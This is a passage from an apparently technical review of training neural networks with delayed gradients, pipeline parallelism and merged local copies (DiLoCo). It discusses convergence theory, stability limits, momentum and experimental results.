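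The positive signs are weaker evidence than they seem, because the gradients themselves determine where the run ends. Suppose every step were an independent random vector of the same length. With n steps left, including the current one, the cosine between the current step and the sum of all n would be about 1/√n. This is 0.01 with 10,000 steps left and 0.0018 with 300,000 left (about 60 epochs of the ImageNet run). A random walk would therefore also appear to head steadily for its end point. The stability of the cosine on CIFAR-10 is more informative, since a random walk's cosine would keep rising. Guille-Escuret and colleagues warn that the end point must be chosen carefully, and they leave out the last epoch because the final step points exactly at the final weights.

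Tran and colleagues measured convexity more directly, using the final weights x* of an earlier run as the target. Their convexity ratio is

Σ ∇f(x_t)·(x_t − x*) / Σ (f(x_t) − f(x*)),

with both sums running over the training steps. For a convex loss the ratio is at least 1, by the tangent inequality. A ratio K between 0 and 1 still allows the convex proof, but with an error bound 1/K times as large. A negative ratio rules it out. They also tested whether the loss looked convex between successive points of the run.

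| Network and data | Between successive points | Convexity ratio |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | convex | above 0.5 with SGD, above 1 with AdamW |
| BERT, web text | alternates | 0.1 to 1 |
| GPT-2, the Pile | convex | negative |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | not convex | similar to GPT-2 |

GPT-2's loss looks convex from one step to the next, but not when measured against the end of another run. The loss (ab − 1)² can behave the same way. Gradient descent started at a = b = 0.5 moves along the line a = b = x to the minimum at x = 1. With (1, 1) as the target, the ratio at a single point is 4x/(x + 1), which rises from 1.33 to 2, so the run satisfies the inequality that the convex proof needs. With the equally good minimum (−1, −1) as the target, the ratio is 4x/(x − 1), which is −4 at the start and violates the inequality. A network has a huge number of such equivalent minima, and two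 runs may approach different ones. That difference might explain part of GPT-2's negative ratio, although Tran and colleagues did not test this.

Bu and colleagues point out that the convex proof needs the tangent inequality only at the points training visits, and only towards a few targets. A loss can therefore meet this condition even if it has saddles and bad minima elsewhere. But nobody can check the condition in advance, because the path and its end point are known only after training. Delayed gradients also change the path, so checking a run without delay does not guarantee that the condition holds with delay.

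For the same reason, a fitted curve is not a guarantee. In the theorem, D and G are properties of the problem that limit the error of every run. Bu and colleagues instead choose whatever constants match the observed losses, so the next run could end above the curve without contradicting the theorem. L_∞ is the level at which runs of this kind appear to flatten out, not the lowest possible loss, and it could belong to a poor valley. The two-neuron network stuck at a loss of 2/9 would fit the formula perfectly, with L_∞ = 2/9 and Q = 0. The agreement is good evidence about how quickly well-tuned training settles, but it can't show that the final loss is close to the best.

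### SGD in theory, AdamW and Muon in practice

Most of the theorems cover plain SGD, while most large language models are trained with AdamW or, increasingly, Muon. AdamW, which is Adam with a separate weight-decay step, divides each weight's averaged gradient by a running measure of that gradient's size, so a gradient that is consistently ten times larger produces roughly the same update. Defazio notes that after an initial period, Adam's steps resemble those of a method that uses only the sign of each gradient entry.

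Updates that use only the sign of each batch's gradient can be wrong on average, which violates an assumption of standard SGD proofs. Suppose one batch in ten gives a weight a gradient of +10 and the other nine give −1. The average gradient is +0.1, so SGD lowers the weight on average, but the sign-based update raises it nine times out of ten. Averaging over many batches before taking the sign reduces this error, but a proof still has to account for the error that remains.

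Schaipp and colleagues acknowledge the same mismatch between theory and evidence in their work on convex-looking curves. Their bound is for SGD, but almost all of their evidence comes from Adam or AdamW. The bound also cannot explain why one optimiser performs better than another.

For Muon the theory is closer to practice. Riabinin and colleagues point out that earlier proofs treated the whole network as a single layer, whereas the real algorithm updates each layer separately. Their theorem covers separate layers, noisy gradients and curvature that grows with the gradient. In the deterministic case it also allows step sizes that adapt to each layer. It again guarantees a small gradient at the best point of the run. But Muon was designed only for hidden layers, and practitioners usually train the first and last layers with AdamW. A convergence theorem for Muon with delayed gradients therefore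 does not cover the updates to those layers in a typical run.

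## What happens when real networks are trained with delayed gradients?

Delayed gradients can ruin the training of a real network or leave its final loss almost unchanged, depending mainly on the learning rate, the optimiser and the length of the delay. The experiments range from speech and image networks of the 2010s to a language model with 10 billion weights. Most compare errors on unseen data, which the convergence theorems do not cover, and only some measure training time.

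### From DistBelief to backup workers

In *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks* (2012), Dean, Corrado and colleagues described DistBelief, a Google system that trained networks asynchronously on thousands of machines. Copies of the network each worked through their own share of the data and updated one shared set of weights without waiting for one another. The method worked best with Adagrad, which gives each weight its own learning rate and lowers it as that weight's squared gradients add up.

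For a speech-recognition network with 42 million weights, the fastest set-up used 200 copies of the model with Adagrad. The cluster reached the same accuracy as a single graphics processor (GPU) in less than a tenth of the time, but used far more hardware. Dean and colleagues also trained an image network with 1.7 billion weights. It correctly classified over 15% of test images into 21,000 categories, a relative improvement of more than 60% over the best earlier result that they knew of. They acknowledged that little theory supported the method for non-convex losses. To keep training stable, they started with a single copy and added the others later.

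Another Google team, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2017), later found in *Revisiting Distributed Synchronous SGD* that waiting worked better. They first measured the delay when 40 asynchronous workers trained Inception, an 18-layer image classifier, on ImageNet. The average delay was 39.0 updates in the bottom layer, as the theory predicts for 40 workers that are always busy, but only 14.5 in the top layer. A worker reads the weights from the bottom layer up as it computes a prediction, then sends gradients from the top layer down, so the top layer has the shortest time between reading and updating. The theorems simplify this by using a single delay τ for all layers.

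Chen and colleagues isolated the effect of delay by training a small network on MNIST with deliberately old gradients. The test error rose from 0.36% without delay to 0.47% at an average delay of 20 and 0.79% at 50. Training became much less stable above a delay of about 15, so they had to introduce the delay gradually, lower the initial learning rate and sometimes restart from new random weights. They reported the best runs, so a typical run probably did worse.

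But waiting for every gradient slowed training. With 100 synchronous workers, the 98th gradient arrived within two seconds in 80% of steps, but the last one arrived that quickly in only 30%, and the longest wait was 310 seconds. Chen and colleagues therefore had the server ignore the last few gradients of each step, a strategy called backup workers that Begunov and Tyurin later analysed. Chen and colleagues estimated that a cluster of 100 machines would train fastest if it ignored the last four gradients of each step.

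On ImageNet, this method converged 3 hours later than asynchronous training when both used 53 workers, but 6 hours sooner with 106 and 18 hours sooner with 212. Its test accuracy was about half a percentage point higher. For PixelCNN, a network that generates images, it cut the time to reach a given test loss from 40 hours to less than 13, while asynchronous training never reached that loss.

Chen and colleagues also showed that faster training need not lead to a better result. In synchronous runs, training with a learning rate of 1.125 reached 75% accuracy 1.5 times as fast as training with a rate of 4.5, but it levelled off at 77.3%, compared with 78.2% for the higher rate. A comparison that stops early can therefore favour a method with lower final accuracy.

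Asynchronous training can still save time on small networks. In *Asynchronous stochastic gradient descent with decoupled backpropagation and layer-wise updates*, Fokam, Nazeer and colleagues (2024) reduce staleness by updating each layer as soon as its gradient is ready. They also compute predictions and gradients in separate threads. On three GPUs, their method trained the image classifier ResNet-18 to 94.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 249 seconds, compared with 338 seconds for synchronous training, although it needed slightly more passes through the data.

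### Delay makes sharp minima unstable

The bounds on the number of updates do not explain why a network should make more errors on new data even after very long training with delay. Giladi and colleagues looked for an explanation in the stability limit they had derived for quadratic losses. At a learning rate η and a constant delay τ, training can settle only at minima whose sharpness is below

(2/η) sin(π/(4τ + 2)).

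Delay therefore changes which minima training can reach. For the two-weight loss (ab − 1)², the minimum at (a, 1/a) has sharpness 2(a² + 1/a²), which is at least 4. With a learning rate of η = 0.1 and no delay, the stability limit on sharpness is 20, so every minimum with a between 0.32 and 3.15 is stable. A delay of 2 lowers the limit to 6.2, so only minima with a between 0.61 and 1.65 are stable. With a delay of 4 or more, the limit is below 4 and no minimum is stable, so training can settle at one only if the learning rate is reduced.

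Giladi and colleagues tested this by training VGG-11, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 without delay for 10,000 epochs, until it had settled at a minimum. They then introduced a delay, changed the learning rate and continued training. Below a certain learning rate, the weights stayed at the minimum. Above it, the weights left the minimum, and higher rates made them leave sooner. The threshold was about 0.8/τ, inversely proportional to the delay τ, as the formula predicts.

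After leaving a minimum, the network settled at another one, where its error on new data was as low as before. But when Giladi and colleagues used the same delay and learning rate from the start of training, the network typically ended with a higher error. The final error therefore depends on the path taken early in training as well as on the stability of the final minimum.

They measured this gap with a convolutional network on MNIST and a delay of τ = 32. After 2,000 epochs, validation error was higher than without delay unless they reduced the learning rate in proportion to 1/τ. The best rate was 0.01, and training did not converge at rates above 0.05. With VGG-11, the error was also lowest at learning rates slightly below the stability threshold. The theory predicts which minima are stable, but not which of them generalize well. Theories that flat minima generalize better would suggest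 that delay helps, because it excludes the sharpest minima.

The remedy is to start with the learning rate that suits the combined batch of all workers and divide it by the delay. The table gives validation accuracy for four networks. The fair comparison for training with delayed gradients is large-batch training, because 32 workers that wait for one another average their gradients into one large batch.

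| Network and data | Small batch, no delay | Large batch, no delay | Delay 32, small-batch settings | Delay 32, reduced rate | Same, 30% more epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-44, CIFAR-10 | 92.9% | 90.4% | 10.0% | 88.6% | 91.7% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 89.8% | 84.6% | 10.0% | 61.4% | 84.7% |
| C3, CIFAR-100 | 60.0% | 57.9% | 1.0% | 54.0% | 58.9% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 76.8% | 72.9% | 17.8% | 70.4% | 73.8% |

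Three of the four networks did no better than guessing without the remedy, but all four trained with it. Training for 30% more epochs brought their results slightly above the large-batch results, though still below the small-batch ones. Asynchronous training would save time only if its faster updates more than made up for the extra epochs, and Giladi and colleagues did not measure whether they did.

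### Pipelines and their idle time

Large language models give engineers a new reason to accept delay. If a model does not fit on one chip, they can use pipeline parallelism, which splits the model's layers into P stages and places each stage on different chips. They also divide each batch into M micro-batches, which pass forward through the stages one after another. The gradients return in reverse order.

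In synchronous training, the last stage has nothing to do until the first micro-batch arrives, and the first stage has to wait for gradients to return. Under the standard schedule, each stage is idle for the time it would take to process P − 1 micro-batches. The ratio of idle time to work is therefore

(P − 1)/M.

With 16 stages, idle time makes each step take 1.94 times as long when there are 16 micro-batches and 1.23 times as long when there are 64. DualPipe, a newer schedule from the technical report on the language model DeepSeek-V3, reduces these factors to about 1.3–1.4 and 1.1, according to calculations by Zmushko, Petrov and colleagues (2026) in *One-Step Gradient Delay is Not a Barrier for Large-Scale Asynchronous Pipeline Parallel*. These figures come from formulas, and Zmushko and colleagues did not measure how much time asynchronous training saves in practice.

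Asynchronous pipelines avoid the idle time by starting new micro-batches before the old gradients have returned. In PipeDream, an early design, each stage updates its weights as soon as it has computed a gradient. The last stage can do this immediately, so its delay is zero. In a pipeline with P stages, the first stage makes P − 1 other updates while a micro-batch travels to the end of the pipeline and back. With 16 stages, the delays range from 15 updates in the first stage to zero in the last. Each stage also has to store several old versions of its weights, so that it computes each gradient with the same weights it used for the prediction.

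PipeDream-2BW instead updates the weights once per batch, after collecting the gradients of all M micro-batches. If M is at least P − 1, every gradient returns in time for the update after next, so the delay is exactly one update in every stage, regardless of the number of stages. Each stage then needs only one extra copy of its weights. But each update covers a whole batch, so a delay of one update can involve as much data as a delay of many updates in PipeDream.

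### Training language models with PipeDream

*Nesterov Method for Asynchronous Pipeline Parallel Optimization* (Ajanthan, Ramasinghe and colleagues, 2025) adapts a standard form of momentum to PipeDream's delays. Nesterov momentum computes each gradient at a point slightly ahead of the current weights, in the direction they are already moving. With delay, this point can serve as a guess of where the weights will be when the gradient arrives. Ajanthan and colleagues proved that their method converges under a fixed delay, and in experiments with language models of up to 1 billion weights, it outperformed synchronous training. But the result depends on the length of the pipeline. According to Zmushko and colleagues, the Nesterov paper's own results with 16 stages show a validation loss more than 0.2 above that of synchronous training.

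Jung, Shin and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Staleness in Asynchronous Pipeline Parallelism via Basis Rotation*, rotated the coordinates in which the optimiser works. Adam-type optimisers scale each weight's update separately, but the directions in which the loss curves most can involve many weights at once. Jung and colleagues estimate better directions from the gradients and apply the scaling along those instead. They tested models with 95 million to 1 billion weights in pipelines of up to 32 stages. With 32 stages, their method needed far fewer extra steps to reach a target loss than plain PipeDream, Ajanthan and colleagues' method or a third method that uses lower learning rates for pipeline stages with longer delays.

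All these models were trained on only 1 billion tokens, which is one token per weight for the largest. The theory suggests that delay harms training most in its early stages, so longer runs might show smaller differences between the methods.

### One step of delay with different optimisers

Zmushko and colleagues compared ten optimisers under PipeDream-2BW's constant delay of one. They trained language models with 135 million and 360 million weights on 20 tokens per weight, using the same settings for each delayed run as for its synchronous counterpart. The table gives the larger model's validation loss for five of the optimisers. Adan and NAdam are relatives of Adam that use Nesterov momentum, and SOAP applies Adam-like updates in rotated coordinates.

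| Optimiser | Synchronous | Delay of one | Increase | Delay of one with error feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 2.578 | 2.590 | 0.012 | 2.583 |
| Adan | 2.641 | 2.651 | 0.010 | 2.653 |
| SOAP | 2.581 | 2.608 | 0.027 | 2.590 |
| NAdam | 2.651 | 2.694 | 0.043 | 2.703 |
| AdamW | 2.612 | 2.890 | 0.278 | 2.640 |

The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct next token. An increase of 0.278 means that this probability is typically 24% lower, while Muon's increase of 0.012 lowers it by about 1%. Delayed Muon also did better than AdamW without any delay, so switching from delayed AdamW to delayed Muon improved the loss more here than removing AdamW's delay did.

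Zmushko and colleagues could not fully explain why AdamW does so badly with delayed gradients. Its delayed updates differ from fresh ones no more than Muon's do. Removing the delay from the output layer hardly helped, so that layer is not the only cause. When they delayed only AdamW's running average of gradients, and not its running measure of their size, the loss was almost as high as with a full delay. The result for SOAP supports Jung and colleagues' approach, since SOAP also rotates the coordinates and delay hurts it only a tenth as much as AdamW.

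Smaller batches reduced the gap, and for some optimisers nearly removed it, as the theory predicts for noisier gradients. But very small batches also made synchronous training worse, so the best delayed runs used batches only slightly smaller than those in the best synchronous runs.

In a model with 2 billion weights, the gap stayed about the same from 50 billion to 200 billion training tokens. The largest test used a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its weights for each token, in this case 0.65 billion out of 10 billion. After 200 billion tokens, Muon reached a loss of 1.906 with synchronous training and 1.911 with a delay of one. With a correction called error feedback, the delayed run also reached 1.906. The two models with equal loss scored similarly on most of eight benchmarks. The largest difference was on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, where the synchronous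 model scored 59.0% and the corrected one 56.7%.

PipeDream's unequal delays were harder to overcome. Muon with high momentum and error feedback matched synchronous training with four stages, but with 16 stages even this combination ended more than 0.03 above it. PipeDream also makes more frequent updates from smaller batches, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of unequal delays.

### Error feedback

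Error feedback corrects each step once the information that was missing from it has arrived. Let u_t be the step that the optimiser computes from the gradient at x_t. Synchronous training applies it immediately, while training with a delay of one applies the previous step instead:

x_{t+1} = x_t − u_{t−1}.

By the time u_{t−1} is available, the previous update has already used u_{t−2} in its place. To correct that mistake, the algorithm has to add back u_{t−2} and subtract u_{t−1}. It does this together with the current delayed update:

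x_{t+1} = x_t − u_{t−1} + (u_{t−2} − u_{t−1}) = x_t − 2u_{t−1} + u_{t−2}.

This correction is also a form of look-ahead. If y_t = x_t + u_{t−2}, the update becomes y_{t+1} = y_t − u_{t−1}, so y follows the ordinary delayed rule. The gradients are computed at x_t = y_t − u_{t−2}, which is where y would be if it repeated its last step. Zmushko and colleagues note that an earlier method, SAPipe, uses almost the same correction, derived by predicting future weights.

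When plain gradient steps with ηa = 0.1 are used to minimise a quadratic with curvature a, each update eventually multiplies the distance to the minimum by 0.900 without delay, 0.887 with a delay of one step, and 0.901 with the same delay and error feedback. Error feedback therefore almost restores the undelayed behaviour when steps are small. But it lowers the largest stable value of ηa from 1 to 0.618, because the update now depends on a gradient that is two steps old.

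On the 360-million-weight model, error feedback removed 90% of the loss increase caused by delay with AdamW and 71% with Muon, but made Adan and NAdam slightly worse. It requires storing one more copy of the weights. When Zmushko and colleagues applied the correction to the gradients before the optimiser processed them, training diverged. They also tested an older remedy, which adjusts a stale gradient for how far the weights have since moved, but it had no effect when the adjustment was small and did harm when it was large.

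### What the theorems for delayed Muon assume

Zmushko and colleagues' main theorem bounds the loss of Muon with delayed gradients and weight decay. It assumes that the loss is star-convex, meaning that for some global minimum x*, every other point x and every α between 0 and 1,

f(αx* + (1 − α)x) ≤ αf(x*) + (1 − α)f(x).

This condition is weaker than convexity, because it covers only lines that end at x*. Even so, real networks are not known to satisfy it. The function (ab − 1)² does not, because the loss is higher halfway between (1, 1) and (−1, −1) than at those two minima. Swapping neurons can cause the same problem.

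Two theorems in the appendix do not assume star convexity. They cover delayed Muon with and without error feedback, but not with weight decay. They assume smoothness and bounded noise, and guarantee only that the gradient is small at some point in the run. The evidence that these 10-billion-weight runs reach a good final loss therefore comes only from the experiment.

The proof also seems to underestimate the effect of delay. It adds up the errors of successive stale gradients as if they were independent noise, although they can all point in the same direction. Allowing for this adds a term of order Lητ to the bound. Even without delay, the bound contains a term of order Lη/α, where α is now the weight of the newest gradient in the momentum. With α = 0.05 and a delay of one, this term is much larger than the added one, so the conclusion hardly changes.

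### More momentum or less?

Researchers disagree about how to set momentum when gradients are late. Mitliagkas, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchrony begets Momentum, with an Application to Deep Learning*, recommend less of it, because random delays already have the same effect as momentum. Suppose that M workers take independent, exponentially distributed times to compute their gradients. A gradient then has delay l with probability (1 − μ)μ^l, where μ = 1 − 1/M. The expected update is

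−η(1 − μ)[∇f(x_t) + μ∇f(x_{t−1}) + μ²∇f(x_{t−2}) + …].

Training with delayed gradients in effect applies a running average of past gradients, which is also what momentum computes. Ten workers produce an implicit momentum of 0.9, the value practitioners usually choose for explicit momentum. If they add explicit momentum as well, the total can be too high.

Mitliagkas and colleagues tested this by counting the steps that networks needed to reach a target loss. On CIFAR images with 16 asynchronous groups of machines, tuning the momentum instead of fixing it at 0.9 cut the steps by a factor of about 2.5, and allowing negative momentum cut them by another factor of 2. On ImageNet, eight groups needed no more steps than one after tuning, although this test began 4,000 steps into training. *Omnivore* (2016), which describes the system used in these experiments, also reports that lower explicit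 momentum removed the penalty for staleness. *YellowFin and the Art of Momentum Tuning* (2017) automates the adjustment by measuring the total momentum during training and lowering the explicit part until the total reaches its target.

Giladi and colleagues reached similar advice in a different way. They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, on ImageNet with 32 asynchronous workers. With standard momentum, the validation error was 28.1%, compared with 23.8% for synchronous training. Turning momentum off reduced the error to 25.5%, and having each worker keep its own momentum reduced it to 25.4%.

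Zmushko and colleagues found the opposite: higher momentum generally reduced the loss from a one-step delay. Ajanthan and colleagues had credited a similar benefit to Nesterov's look-ahead, but Zmushko and colleagues also saw it in optimisers without one. One likely reason is that a running average with high momentum changes slowly. If the old average has weight β and the newest gradient has weight 1 − β, then missing the newest gradient changes the average by

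(1 − β)(g_t − m_{t−1}),

where g_t is that gradient and m_{t−1} is the old average. At β = 0.95, the average is off by 5% of the difference between the two, and at β = 0.99 by only 1%.

The studies differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement.

| | Mitliagkas and colleagues | Giladi and colleagues | Zmushko and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | SGD | SGD | Muon, Adam-type methods and others |
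| Effect of momentum on a steady gradient | lengthens the step | leaves the step unchanged | leaves the step unchanged |
| Delay | random, 15 on average with 16 groups | about 32, mostly constant | constant, one |
| Measure | steps to a target loss | final validation error | loss compared with synchronous training |

The type of delay matters because Mitliagkas and colleagues' argument relies on the delay being random. A constant delay always uses the gradient from the same number of steps earlier, so it does not average past gradients and creates no momentum of this kind.

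The length of the delay also matters. For SGD on a quadratic with momentum m and a delay of one, Giladi and colleagues' characteristic equation is

z² − (1 + m)z + m + (1 − m)ηa = 0.

The product of its two roots is m + (1 − m)ηa. Stability ends when this product reaches 1, which happens at ηa = 1 for every value of m. Momentum therefore does not change the stability limit at a delay of one, although it raises the limit when there is no delay and lowers it at long delays. At a delay of 32, a momentum of 0.9 lowers the limit from 0.048 to 0.041. This modest change may not explain the whole improvement on ImageNet.

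But longer delays do not always require less momentum. Zmushko and colleagues tested Muon in the original PipeDream with up to 16 stages, where delays reach 15 updates, and raising its momentum from 0.95 to 0.99 reduced the final loss at every pipeline length they tried. Muon equalises the singular values of its momentum matrix, so momentum cannot make its steps much longer, and the stability limit for SGD does not apply.

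More momentum does not help every optimiser. For AdamW on the smaller model, raising momentum from 0.9 to 0.95 increased the loss with delayed gradients from 3.16 to 3.23, and raising it to 0.99 made even synchronous training worse. The results support high momentum for Muon with constant delays, and low or carefully tuned momentum for SGD with long or random delays. None of these studies varied the optimiser, the length of the delay and its randomness separately, so it is unclear which of the three matters most.

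## When can separately trained copies of a network be merged?

In the experiments with delayed gradients, the machines exchange data at every update, which is practical inside one data centre but too slow between distant ones. At 16 bits per weight, the gradient of a model with 10 billion weights is 20 gigabytes, which takes 16 seconds to send over a link of 10 gigabits per second. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, estimate that computing one training step for a model of that size takes only 0.8 seconds.

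Local updates avoid most of this traffic. Each worker trains its own copy of the network for many steps before the workers merge their copies, usually by some form of weight averaging. Because the training loss is non-convex, averaging two good networks can produce a bad one.

### What averaging does to the loss

If the loss is convex, the average x̄ of M weight vectors is never worse than the vectors are on average:

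f(x̄) ≤ (1/M) Σ f(x_i).

Networks have no such guarantee. For example, two networks with the same neurons in a different order compute the same function, but their average may compute a useless one. Smoothness provides a weaker guarantee. If f is L-smooth, then f(x) + (L/2)‖x‖² is convex, and applying the inequality to this sum gives

f(x̄) ≤ (1/M) Σ f(x_i) + (L/2) · (1/M) Σ ‖x_i − x̄‖².

How close the copies must stay for merging to be safe therefore depends on L. If every copy is at a distance of 0.1 from the average, merging adds at most 0.005 to the loss when L = 1, but it could add as much as 5 when L = 1,000. Tran and colleagues often measured values of L above 1,000 in real networks, so in practice only experiments can show which copies will merge well.

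The two-weight loss (ab − 1)² illustrates why shared training helps. Suppose two copies start at the saddle at the origin, and the noise in their first batches pushes one to (0.1, 0.05) and the other to (−0.1, −0.05). With small steps they end near (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Their average is back at the saddle, where the loss is 1. Now suppose that a single copy trains to (0.5, 0.5) before splitting into two, and noise pushes these to (0.6, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.6). The shared phase has already determined which valley both copies will reach. They end at about (1.03, 0.97) and (0.97, 1.03), and the loss of their average is below one millionth.

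Frankle and colleagues (2019) devised a test for this in real networks in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They train two copies of a network to completion, each with a different random order of the data and different random alterations of the images, then measure the error along the straight line between their final weights. If the error hardly rises above its level at the two endpoints, the trained networks are linearly mode connected, and the network they were copied from counts as stable to SGD noise. They repeat the test with copies made later and later in training to find when the network becomes stable.

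According to *Model Merging* (2026), these experiments found that standard image classifiers become stable early in training. After that, the random order of the data no longer determines which linearly connected region a run ends in. Stability also matters for pruning, which removes most of a network's connections. Frankle and colleagues found that the sparsest subnetworks they could identify trained to full accuracy only if the full network was stable.

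### DiLoCo

The test lets two copies train to the end without contact. A training system can merge them much more often, so that they never drift far apart. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted this approach to language models. Each round has four steps:

1. The server sends the shared weights x to all workers.
2. Each worker takes H steps with AdamW, the inner optimiser, on its own part of the data and arrives at weights x_i.
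3. The server averages the differences x − x_i. This average is the outer gradient, Δ.
4. The server treats Δ as if it were a gradient and takes one step with an outer optimiser, which is SGD with Nesterov momentum.

If the server simply subtracted Δ from x, the new weights would be the plain average of the copies. Douillard and colleagues found that this worked poorly. The Nesterov step instead keeps a momentum vector m and computes

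m ← βm + Δ, then x ← x − γ(Δ + βm).

A common choice is γ = 0.7 and β = 0.9. If Δ stayed the same from round to round, m would grow to 10Δ and each outer step would be 7Δ, which is seven times the distance from the old weights to the average of the copies. In practice, successive outer gradients are only partly aligned, so the factor is smaller. But the merged model is still usually not an average of the copies, so the inequality for averages does not apply to it, even when the loss is convex.

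In the main experiment, a model with 150 million weights first trained normally for 24,000 steps. Eight workers then ran 128 rounds of 500 inner steps. The table gives perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. The times exclude communication.

| Training after the first 24,000 steps | Data | Time | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
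| Eight workers, averaging gradients at every step | 8× | 1× | 15.30 |
| Eight workers, DiLoCo | 8× | 1× | 15.02 |
| One worker, eight times as many steps | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

DiLoCo did slightly better than synchronous training on the same amount of data, although its workers communicated 500 times less often. Merging every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. Douillard and colleagues clustered the text so that each worker trained on a different kind, but splitting it at random gave almost the same result.

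Skipping the shared early training and beginning local updates from random weights made the final perplexity only about 0.1 worse. This contradicts earlier findings on image classifiers. It can still be reconciled with the need for shared early training, because all eight copies started from the same random weights and returned to common weights every 500 steps, so none had long to drift into a different valley.

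### Larger models merge better

Charles and colleagues tested how DiLoCo's performance changes with model size. They compared it with synchronous training, tuning each method separately and training both on the same number of tokens (20 per weight at most sizes). DiLoCo merged its copies every 30 steps. They searched for the best settings for models of up to 2.4 billion weights, then extrapolated from these to choose settings for models of 4 and 10 billion. The table shows the loss on unseen text.

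| Weights | Synchronous | One copy | Two copies | Four copies | Eight copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | 3.482 | 3.508 | 3.554 | 3.621 |
| 550 million | 2.653 | 2.645 | 2.657 | 2.673 | 2.698 |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | 2.317 | 2.323 | 2.332 | 2.351 |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | 2.086 | 2.086 | 2.096 | not tested |

With one copy, DiLoCo has nothing to merge and only adds an outer momentum step every 30 updates, yet it beats ordinary training at every size. Part of DiLoCo's success therefore comes from its outer optimiser, so comparing several copies with one is a fairer way to isolate the effect of training separately. The gap in loss between eight copies and one falls from 0.139 at 35 million weights to 0.034 at 2.4 billion. With two copies, the gap has vanished at 10 billion.

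Douillard and colleagues suggested that larger models suffer less interference when their weights are averaged. That would fit the theory of very wide networks. Near the start of training, the predictions of these networks depend almost linearly on their weights, so averaging their weights is almost the same as averaging their predictions.

Despite this trend, many copies may not match synchronous training even in the largest models. Charles and colleagues fitted a separate power law to each column, and the fitted curves predict that four copies would overtake synchronous training at around 4 billion weights and eight copies at around 10 billion. But at 10 billion, four copies were still 0.3% worse.

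The saving in communication is much larger than these differences. In simulations, keeping the chips busy half the time while training a 10-billion-weight model requires a link of about 105 gigabits per second for synchronous training, but only 1.4 if the copies merge every 100 steps. DiLoCo also works with larger batches, so it can use more chips at once. The best outer learning rate hardly depends on model size, so engineers can tune it on a small model.

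### What the theory covers

*Understanding Outer Optimizers in Local SGD* (Khaled, Kale and colleagues, 2025) proves guarantees for training with inner and outer steps. The theorems assume a convex, L-smooth loss and gradient noise of at most σ². They also assume that all workers draw from the same data distribution, use plain SGD for the inner steps and wait for one another at every merge. They therefore do not cover deep networks, AdamW or the clustered data in DiLoCo's main experiment.

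If M workers run K rounds of H steps and the server averages their weights, the best guarantee on the expected error is, up to constants,

LR²/(KH) + σR/√(MKH) + (Lσ²R⁴/(HK²))^(1/3),

where R is again the distance from the start to a minimum. The first two terms are the same as for synchronous training with equally many steps. The third comes from drift, because each copy follows its own noise between merges. Take L = σ² = 1, R = 10, eight workers and a million steps per worker. The first two terms are then 0.0001 and 0.0035. The drift term is 0.0067 if the workers merge every 30 steps and 0.017 if they merge every 500. It falls to the level of the noise term only if they merge about every four steps, so this worst-case bound is much more pessimistic than the experiments.

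Khaled and colleagues also explain what the outer learning rate γ does. On the one-weight loss (a/2)x², one round without noise changes x to

[1 − γ(1 − (1 − ηa)^H)] x.

With ηa = 0.001 and 500 inner steps, each copy covers 39% of the distance to the minimum. An outer learning rate of 2.5 would cover nearly the whole distance in one round. A large outer rate can thus make up for an inner rate that is too small, but not for one so large that the copies diverge.

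Momentum β has a similar effect, since it multiplies the effective outer rate by 1/(1 − β), which gives the factor of 7 in DiLoCo. The theorem for ordinary momentum allows such a factor, but with γ = 0.7, β = 0.9 and 500 inner steps it requires an inner learning rate below about 1/(50,000L). A separate theorem covers Nesterov's method in the outer loop, where the part of the error that does not depend on noise falls as 1/(K²H) instead of 1/(KH), so more frequent merging helps more. Unlike DiLoCo, which uses fixed momentum, that version raises its momentum during training.

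For non-convex losses, Khaled and colleagues cite a guarantee by Sun and colleagues (2024) that also allows workers to have different data. It requires small inner steps, and earlier analyses of this kind typically need a learning rate of order 1/(LH). With steps that small, the copies barely move apart during a round, so smoothness alone makes merging safe. Such proofs do not explain why copies that have moved much further can still merge well.

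Another obstacle is that the outer gradient is generally not the gradient of any function, as Charles and colleagues point out. It is the sum of steps that AdamW took at many different weights, so the convergence theorems for SGD do not apply to the outer loop, even when no worker is late.

### Merging without waiting

DiLoCo's workers rarely communicate, but they still wait for the slowest one at the end of each round. *Asynchronous Local-SGD Training for Language Modeling* (Liu, Chhaparia and colleagues, 2024) removes that wait. The server applies each worker's outer gradient as soon as it arrives, and the worker continues from the updated weights. The experiments used a model with 20 million weights, four workers with simulated speeds, and 50 inner steps per round.

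Asynchronous DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 44.27, compared with 41.35 for ordinary DiLoCo. The result was the same when all four workers were equally fast, so unequal speeds were not the main problem. Without outer momentum, asynchronous training did better than synchronous training.

Suppose four equally fast workers return outer gradients at the same moment. A synchronous server averages them and updates its momentum once, so 90% of the old momentum remains. An asynchronous server makes four separate updates, after which only 0.9⁴, or about 66%, remains. The four updates also move the model's weights further. Reducing the outer learning rate would shorten these steps, but the contribution of earlier rounds to the momentum would still decay too quickly. Liu and colleagues consider this part of the explanation but say the precise cause remains unclear.

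Liu and colleagues first tried older remedies, which helped little: giving late updates less weight, discarding very late ones, and correcting each update for how far the weights had changed in the meantime. They then combined two changes of their own. With delayed Nesterov, the server applies each outer gradient immediately but without momentum, and updates the momentum only once every few arrivals, using the average of the gradients received. With dynamic local updates, slower workers take fewer inner steps. A worker half as fast as the fastest takes 25 steps instead of 50, so both finish at about the same time.

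Together, these changes lowered the perplexity to 41.13, and the fast workers no longer had to wait. However, the second change works by removing most of the staleness. When all workers are equally fast, the combined method is the same as synchronous DiLoCo. The combined method also did not solve the problem of scale, since with 16 workers, ordinary training with a batch 16 times as large gave a lower perplexity than either form of DiLoCo. Liu and colleagues tested models of up to 150 million weights and did not prove that their method converges.

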